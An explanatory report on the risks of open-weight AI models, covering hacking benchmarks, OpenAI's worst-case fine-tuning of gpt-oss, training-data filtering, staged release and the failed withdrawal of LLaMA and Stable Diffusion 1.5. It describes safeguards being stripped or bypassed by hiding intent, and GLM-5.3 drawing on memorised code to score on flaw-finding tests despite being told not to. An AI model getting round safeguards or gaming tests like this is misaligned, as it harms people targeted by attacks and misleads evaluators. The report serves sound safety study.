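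The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker could buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help only if V4-Pro sometimes gets past the difficult step.

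### Kimi K3 and the joint test

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI tested the model jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

One test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and has to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing V8 to running any code it chooses on the target, known as arbitrary code execution.

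Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 earned its score entirely from the earlier stages. It did not reach the last stage, arbitrary code execution, on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. An attacker usually needs that stage to take over a computer, so the 32% makes Kimi K3 look more dangerous than it was on this test.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven.

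Even a one-in-ten success rate could be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If that rate held and runs were independent, seven runs would give a 52% chance of at least one success. However, a real company might notice the failed attempts. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, does not penalize models for setting off alarms, and includes an attack route that AISI built in.

The institutes called their findings preliminary. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. They tested the American models with some safeguards turned off to measure the most those models could do. The public versions would have refused more often, while Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

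The security company Irregular, which tests AI models for hacking ability, got similar results on its own copy of Kimi K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the model as the first open-weight one the company had seen complete one of its multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model had completed any of these scenarios, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. In a harder test of finding new flaws in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but did not produce a working attack.

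### Why months and scores can disagree

A lag in months and a gap in scores can give very different impressions because closed models do not improve at a steady rate. Suppose the best closed model scores 20% in January and a new one scores 60% in April. An open model that scores 20% in May is four months behind but 40 points short. If closed models had instead improved from 20% to 22% over a year, an open model that reached 20% at the end of that year would be a year behind but only two points short.

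GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both much stronger, appeared in April. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. AISI warned that its four-month figure did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump.

Defenders can measure how far open models lag behind closed ones at a given level of ability only after an open model reaches that level. Until then, they know only how much time has passed since a closed model reached it. In June 2026, nobody could say how long an open model would take to match Mythos Preview.

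The lag in months is a rough guide to how long a bank has to repair its systems before attackers can use the abilities of today's best closed model without its safeguards. The gap in scores is a rough guide to how much worse the attacks could become when that happens.

Small differences between scores from separate tests mean little. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's evaluation and 24% in the joint report published two weeks later. That difference is almost three times the margin of error CAISI stated for its figure.

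### The lag in other subjects

CAISI found a longer lag when it looked beyond hacking. It judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, and this agrees with AISI's results on short tasks. But when CAISI also counted software engineering, science and mathematics, it judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

The size of the gap varied greatly from test to test, as CAISI's scores show (all in percent):

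| What the test measures | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Solving hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
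| Solving school competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 almost equalled the closed models in mathematics, but every model scored close to 100%, so the test was too easy to separate them. The two software tests are more informative. SWE-Bench Verified is public, so its problems may have entered a model's training data. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored only about half as much as Mythos Preview. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. This fits Clark's suspicion about open models in general, though a single private test is limited evidence.

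CAISI had seen a similar pattern in November 2025, when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. The model scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 at 91.8%. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. It also scored lower on Cybench than gpt-oss, an open-weight model OpenAI had released earlier that year.

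Other estimates of the general lag are in the same range. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months, using data from outside the institute. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. CAISI's estimate of six months for GLM-5.2 is longer than Epoch's partly because the two organisations choose and combine tests differently. The lag in hacking ability matters most for preparation time, because defenders can repair software in advance. A short lag in another dangerous subject, such as biology, would call for other precautions.

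### GLM-5.3 and the level of Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone copy and change the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

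Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's score. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently, but GLM-5.3's score was close to Mythos Preview's, and its lead over GPT-5.5 is large enough that it was probably better at writing exploits. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

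Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) accepted the comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that both models were strong at building complete exploits without human help. They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight releases look dangerous. But it also has an interest in its own models looking better than Z.ai's, which makes its admission about GLM-5.3's ability more credible.

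GLM-5.3 did less well at long attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. But Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

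In a separate test, which gives Pogorelec's article its title, Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. Comparing a program with a remembered original is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Closed models also remember public code, so this problem makes every model look better at finding flaws and does not necessarily distort the measured lag between open and closed models.

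A broader measure also suggests that GLM-5.3 had not caught up with closed models in every respect. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Since GLM-5.3 was released in August, that would put it level with closed models from early 2026, shortly before Mythos Preview.

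Evidence up to early December 2026 suggests that an open-weight model had nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits and had probably passed GPT-5.5. The evidence on complete network attacks is thinner. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs when AISI first tested it, a later version completed it in six, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. Kimi K3 succeeded only once, but with ten runs each, the difference between one success and three could easily be chance.

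### Closed models and Zero Energy

By the time GLM-5.3 approached Mythos Preview, closed models had already improved further. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen cite Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. In September, OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test can no longer measure progress by the leading models.

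AISI had meanwhile built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no route that AISI deliberately left open. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the network and reached their goal without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168.

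AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and there were no active defenders. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result therefore does not show that the public versions could break into a well-defended company. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

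AISI's reports of the first completed attacks on The Last Ones and Zero Energy came only eight months apart. Its December results covered only OpenAI's models, so they don't directly measure how far open-weight models trail on the harder network. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model would reach GPT-6 Astra's level between January and April 2027. That estimate extrapolates from weaker models, and a large jump in capability may take longer to match.

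### How much preparation time a lag allows

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, which was meant to give defenders time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that the selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody writes a fix and the people running the software install it.

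A simple calculation shows how much the length of the lag can matter. Suppose that a closed model reveals a set of flaws and that defenders start fixing the affected systems *d* months after its release. From then on, the number of unfixed systems halves every *h* months. If an open model matches the closed one after a lag of *L* months, the share of systems still exposed is

2^(−(*L* − *d*)/*h*).

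If *L* is shorter than *d*, nobody has started fixing anything and every system is still exposed.

For example, if *d* and *h* are both two months, a ten-month lag gives defenders eight months. That is enough for four halvings, which reduce the exposed share of systems from 100% to about 6%. A four-month lag gives them only two months, enough for one halving. That leaves 50% of systems exposed, eight times as many as with the ten-month lag.

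The table shows what happens if defenders work more slowly or start later. All the inputs are illustrative, not measurements of how quickly organisations repair their systems.

| Lag (*L*) | Start after 2 months, halve every 2 | Start after 2 months, halve every 4 | Start after 4 months, halve every 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% exposed | 71% exposed | 100% exposed |
| 7 months | 18% exposed | 42% exposed | 35% exposed |
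| 10 months | 6% exposed | 25% exposed | 13% exposed |

Because the formula depends on the difference between *L* and *d*, defenders gain as much from starting a month earlier as from a month's extra lag. They cannot control when a Chinese company publishes its next model, but a closed developer can give them access to its own model sooner, which is an argument for programmes such as Glasswing. Organisations outside such a programme may have to wait until the software's makers publish fixes.

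GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. If we assume the two models are equally good at writing exploits, about 35% of systems would be exposed at that point under the first set of illustrative inputs. The true share could be much higher or lower, and it would differ between, say, web browsers that update themselves and hospital equipment that a technician has to update in person.

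The calculation also assumes that nobody can misuse the closed model during the lag. Attackers who can get past its safeguards or steal its weights need not wait for an open model. New software will bring new flaws, and a later model may find old ones that the first model missed, so defenders have to repeat the work with each generation of models.

Assuming a steady rate of repair is also optimistic, because organisations with good technical staff tend to fix their systems first, and some of the rest may never do so. For example, some operators left 1990s export-grade encryption switched on until 2015, despite having had about 15 years to remove it.

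## gpt-oss and filtered training data: precautions before release

Defenders can repair their systems during the capability lag, and the developer of an open-weight model can make the model safer before release. Because the developer cannot take the weights back, it has to decide before release whether the model, and every altered version that other people may make, is safe enough.

People routinely remove the safeguards from open-weight models. In late 2025, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, said in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that a search of Hugging Face turned up about 7,000 models that users had deliberately stripped of safeguards. Hundreds came from OpenAI's gpt-oss alone, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* A careful developer therefore tests an altered version of the model, keeps dangerous knowledge out of its training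 data or gives a few outsiders early access.

### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 after delaying it for extra safety tests. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that refusal rates measure the released version, while someone determined to misuse the model would alter it first, so the researchers made an altered version themselves.

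OpenAI's researchers assumed that someone misusing gpt-oss would have skilled staff, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to refuse almost nothing, which did not make it less capable. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology, with access to the web and specialist data, and at hacking, with 264 practice puzzles. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

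The team compared the results with two standards. The first was OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its hosted model o3 to be below that threshold, so the team used o3 for the comparison. The second standard was the capability of models people could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

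On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. It was generally the best open-weight model at biology, though often by very little. When gpt-oss lacked the extra training and web access, another open-weight model matched or nearly matched it on most of the tests.

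The hacking training had almost no effect. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching public code on a private computer might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

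OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological risk from open models, and this conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model. If anything, the comparison with other open models overstated gpt-oss's relative risk, because the team did not give those models the same extra training. Other limits of the testing could have made gpt-oss look too safe. The training data was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools were simple. The team also tested with 2025 methods, but the weights will still be available to people with better methods.

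A result near o3's level was less reassuring in biology than in hacking, because in July 2025 OpenAI had already treated a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology. Developers could expect open models to reach the same level later.

### Why small additions can become a large risk

Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to added risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models already pose, than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could not usefully intervene afterwards. If someone intent on misuse can already download an equally capable model, keeping a second one private protects nobody and denies honest users its benefits.

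The small increases that Bengio and colleagues warn about can add up. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and experts agree that a score of 60 would be unacceptable. Every developer promises to publish a model only if it beats the best existing one by no more than three points. If a new model comes out every two months and each gains the full three points, the seventh scores 61 after 14 months. Every developer has kept the promise, but the latest model exceeds the experts' limit, and nobody can withdraw the earlier models to restore the old baseline.

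Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk too. Petropoulos and colleagues call OpenAI's standard a moving target and object that the company applied it without outside oversight. SecureBio helped with the tests, but OpenAI chose the threshold and made the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. Under an added-risk rule, a careless developer's release also makes it easier for a careful developer to justify the next one.

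Open models do not always improve in small steps. GLM-5.3 scored far higher on ExploitBench than Kimi K3 had a month earlier, and an added-risk test should have flagged that increase. Scores also may not reflect a change in who can use a model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that one model may be easier to run or adapt than another with the same score, which would give more people the same ability.

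A fixed limit would solve the arithmetic problem, since a model that scored 61 would fail whatever its predecessor scored. But it would work only if nearly all capable developers observed it. Once one published a model above the limit, the others could again argue that holding back achieved nothing. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore want common standards that become stricter as models become more capable, with some weights released only to verified users for approved purposes.

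### Removing hazardous biology from training data

A model that refuses to discuss a subject usually still contains knowledge of it, so a little extra training can make that knowledge accessible again. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI tried to stop a model from acquiring the knowledge at all.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on the same amount of text. One learned from unfiltered data. For the others, the team removed documents about biology that might be relevant to weapons. The stricter filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training data and 9% in a later, more specialised batch. A less strict version used a small AI classifier to keep harmless documents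 that the word list had flagged in the later batch, which reduced the share removed there to 5%.

As a further comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This defence is added after the main training and disrupts the model's processing of hazardous topics.

The team tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the hazardous material than the unfiltered one, and they did no better than chance when they had to assess each answer separately. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects. Circuit breaking worked about as well at this stage.

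The team tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, in up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The filtered models resisted this substantially better than the others. Casper and colleagues report that earlier defences lasted at most several hundred steps when outsiders attacked them. Circuit breaking soon failed even when the team trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a business adapting such a model for innocent purposes could remove the protection by accident.

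Filtering the training data took a day and a half on 80 high-end chips and used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. But a developer has to filter the data before knowing whether the filtering works, and may have to repeat the whole training run if it doesn't. The filters also removed many harmless documents.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the public dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce and dangerous material should be even harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much material an attacker would need.

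The main limit of filtering is that the model can still use information somebody gives it. The team wrote 1,000 new questions, and the filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every defence failed when the team combined further training with the supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person can search for it too, so the model may add little. This is only partly convincing, because experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect that a model that knows a subject would also search it better than one that doesn't. If so, filtering still helps, but a model that searches well could give a novice some of what the filter removed. Nobody had tested this on large models.

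### Where filtering works

OpenAI had less success with filtering in gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology, perhaps because a model can still learn a fact from the half of the documents that remain. Wallace and colleagues draw the encouraging inference that someone misusing gpt-oss might not gain much quickly by training it on more biology.

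Casper and colleagues, who include several AISI researchers, reviewed the evidence and found that filtering training data seems to work when developers remove a broad area of science, but not when they target narrow scientific topics or behaviour such as insulting people. Insulting people, unlike explaining a laboratory technique, doesn't require particular facts.

Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, the ability behind most of the alarm about open models in 2026. The knowledge needed to break into a program overlaps heavily with that needed to repair it. A developer that removed everything about software flaws would probably make its model worse at fixing them, and programmers are among its main customers. *Deep Ignorance* also tested small models with multiple-choice questions, so it does not establish that filtering would protect a model that works independently for hours.

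### What developers reported and how GLM-5.2 behaved

Few developers of leading open models have reported taking these precautions. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, one from each organisation. Six developers reported choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing an altered version of its model. None reported training a model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 covered none of these measures. A developer may take precautions without reporting them, but then outsiders cannot check whether they work.

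The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, an independent non-profit, later tested the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve good or bad purposes. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI tried publicly known ways around the safeguards. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no such purpose, so a misuser who hid their intent would still get plenty of help. The wording of the tasks may explain why SaferAI saw no refusals and CAISI saw many. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though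 fewer than other Chinese ones.

CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so its tests measured only the refusals built into GLM-5.2, not any filters on Z.ai's service. It left those refusals in place, so the results indicate how much the model would hinder a casual misuser, but a more determined one could remove the refusals first.

### GLM-5.3 and staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a small group access first and publishes the weights only after seeing what the group does with the model. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access in controlled environments during the two weeks before it published the weights on 28 August 2026.

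Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, according to Z.ai's documentation, the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected, especially in the later stages of an attack. Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws, so the improvement cannot have been a complete surprise.

Z.ai told Reuters that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen quote one observer who took the precautions as evidence that Chinese practice was becoming more sophisticated. Only the effects of that training are contained in the weights, so the screening and monitoring protect people only where whoever runs the model chooses to use them. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques were usually enough to get past the published model's safeguards.

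GLM-5.3's licence adds little protection. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, so a criminal running the model on a rented server would not need one.

The delay may have helped defenders more. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan the code of open-source projects. If the number of unfixed systems halves every two months, as in the earlier illustration, two extra weeks reduce it by a modest 15% or so, provided defenders know about the flaws when the two weeks begin.

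Developers could also keep part of a model on their own servers during a trial, or make it run only on approved hardware. Casper and colleagues consider both ideas immature. Splitting a model slows it down, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Approved hardware may be too expensive for smaller developers. Both controls end when the developer publishes the full weights.

A trial is most useful if outsiders can test the model before the company makes its final decision. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out 22 days after the model's release, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 came out 20 days after the weights did. Even if Z.ai had handed over the weights on the day it announced GLM-5.3, an evaluation of that length would have finished about a week too late to inform that decision.

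## LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5: attempts to withdraw copied weights

A developer that regrets releasing a model can take down its own copy of the weights and ask other people to delete theirs. Meta tried this in 2023, after its language model LLaMA leaked. In 2024, Runway, an American AI company, removed its download of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, eight months after a researcher reported child abuse images in the model's training data. People kept copies of both models and continued to use them.

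### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and let approved researchers download the weights. About a week later, anyone could get the complete model through BitTorrent. It also appeared on the message board 4chan, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*. A single person with a copy was enough to cause the leak, however carefully Meta chose the researchers.

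Meta sent takedown requests, including a copyright notice to GitHub over a tool that downloaded the weights. Such a request can get a file removed from a website, but a file on BitTorrent stays available as long as someone with a complete copy is online. Meta's legal position was also uncertain, because courts had not settled whether copyright protects numbers that a training algorithm produces.

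On 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how many researchers had received the weights and what the company had done to trace the copies. They argued that Meta should have expected the leak and asked whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers and giving researchers access through an API. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

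The senators feared fraud, malware and harassment, but the misuse they could cite was mild, such as automated conversations on Tinder. They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and soon took offline because it gave false and troubling answers. Taking it offline did not affect the LLaMA weights that other people held.

In July 2023, Meta let anyone download the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, and it released later Llama models the same way. Özcan and colleagues criticise one of these releases because Meta published no assessment of the models against its own safety framework. The leak of the original LLaMA is good evidence of how quickly restricted weights can spread. It is weaker evidence about whether a determined developer could have limited their use over several years, because Meta soon released a better model for free.

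### Child abuse images in the training data

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images from written descriptions and can run on a home computer. Runway released it in 2022, and Stability AI paid for the computing. The developers trained it on part of LAION-5B, a German non-profit's list of links to more than five billion captioned images from a crawl of the web.

David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined the list for *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. Because the law does not let researchers search for such images themselves, Thiel never viewed or downloaded them. He explained the method in an interview, Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

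1. He sent the most suspicious links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view the material, checked the matches.
3. He used mathematical descriptions of the confirmed images, already stored in LAION-5B, to find others with similar content.
4. He sent the new links through PhotoDNA and had an outside classifier look for abuse images that nobody had yet recorded.

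According to 404 Media, the search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. About 30% of the links Thiel checked no longer worked, so he could not see everything the developers had used. He guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

Removing every illegal image from the training data might still have left the model able to produce new ones. The developers had also trained it on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography, and image generators are good at combining things they have learned separately. Thiel knew of at least five cases within a couple of months in which people had apparently used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of schoolchildren.

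LAION took its datasets offline immediately. Correcting them was harder than Thiel had expected, because the published record of changes would have shown which links LAION had removed, giving readers a directory of abuse images. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then the model had long since learned from the original, and Thiel attributed most of the harm to the models.

He recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safety measures. According to Fortune (2023), the aim was to remove the model from all but the most illicit parts of the internet, which was more realistic than deleting every copy. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre also raised a legal question in Forbes's *Stable Diffusion 1.5 Was Trained On Illegal Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023). If a developer trains a model on illegal material, he asked,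 "is the model itself illegal?"

### The 2024 removal and the surviving copies

The main download of Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed online for eight months. In late August 2024, two AI safety researchers writing for IEEE Spectrum asked Hugging Face and Civitai, another model-sharing site, why they still hosted the model. It was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with more than six million downloads in the previous month. Its Hugging Face page disappeared shortly afterwards. The researchers' article, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), reported that Hugging Face denied removing it.

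Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. The researchers thought their questions had prompted the removal. The timing supports this, but Runway never confirmed it.

Civitai kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of versions derived from it. A spokesperson said the site would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Copies soon returned to Hugging Face. In mid-2026, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, a Hugging Face page that a user had set up to preserve the model, still linked to a file identical to Runway's original. The page's stated purpose was technical work such as testing old models, which is a legitimate use.

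### Why a safer version did not replace the old one

Stability AI released a safer successor, Stable Diffusion 2.0, in late 2022, well before Thiel's report. It had removed sexual images from the new model's training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said an open model should not learn from both children and pornography. Some users objected, as The Decoder reported in *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Nearly two years later, version 1.5 still received millions of downloads a month from people and programs.

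A phone can download and install a fix from its maker's server, but a file of weights has no such update channel, and a computer can run it without an internet connection. The developer also has no list of who holds copies. A carmaker recalling faulty brakes can usually trace owners through registration records, but Runway could not know who had saved a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 or passed one to a friend.

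The many derivatives of version 1.5 make it even harder to replace. Users often adapt an image generator with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file of adjustments loaded alongside the original weights. A LoRA might teach the model a drawing style or a particular person's face. It usually works only with the family of models it was made for, so someone with a large collection for version 1.5 couldn't use most of it with 2.0.

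For *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sharing sites and found 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for purposes the sites prohibit or restrict. This is a broad category: about three-quarters of the models were for sexual content, and more than a third copied characters protected by intellectual property law. About 95% were LoRAs. Among the models that named their original model, 4,812 used the first or second generation of Stable Diffusion, four years after Stable Diffusion's release.

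A developer that wanted to correct all of these would have to persuade thousands of strangers to rebuild their work.

### From models to images, websites and users

As withdrawing the model proved difficult, governments and charities put more effort into targeting the images themselves, the sites that distribute tools and the people who use them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them, identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it found 6,310 AI-made images, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

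The 14% rise in 2025 implies a total of about 7,000 in 2024, and Fortune reported that only 13 of those were videos. In 2025 there were 3,443 videos. If IWF counted in the same way each year, still images fell by about a third in 2025 and then rose sharply in 2026. The counts also depend on where IWF looks and what people report to it. The counts are not broken down by the model that made each image, so nobody can use them to measure what Runway's removal achieved.

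Children themselves are reporting more cases. A British service that helps children remove sexual images of themselves had received 420 reports of apparently faked or altered images by October 2026, more than the 397 it received in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian's coverage.

British law forbids AI-made child abuse images. InternetUA reports that it also forbids adapting a model to make them or distributing such a model, and that developing one carries up to five years in prison. When the government announced the offence in February 2025, it said that possessing such a tool would be a crime too. The offence concerns tools made or adapted for abuse, so it covers a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 altered to depict children sexually, but not an ordinary copy kept to draw landscapes.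 The police can therefore act against someone who keeps an altered version before that person makes or shares an image.

American prosecutors have relied on older laws against obscene images. In May 2024, they charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children and sending some to a teenage boy. In February 2025, the judge dismissed a charge of possessing the images at home, on First Amendment grounds, but let the charges of producing and distributing them proceed. The government appealed.

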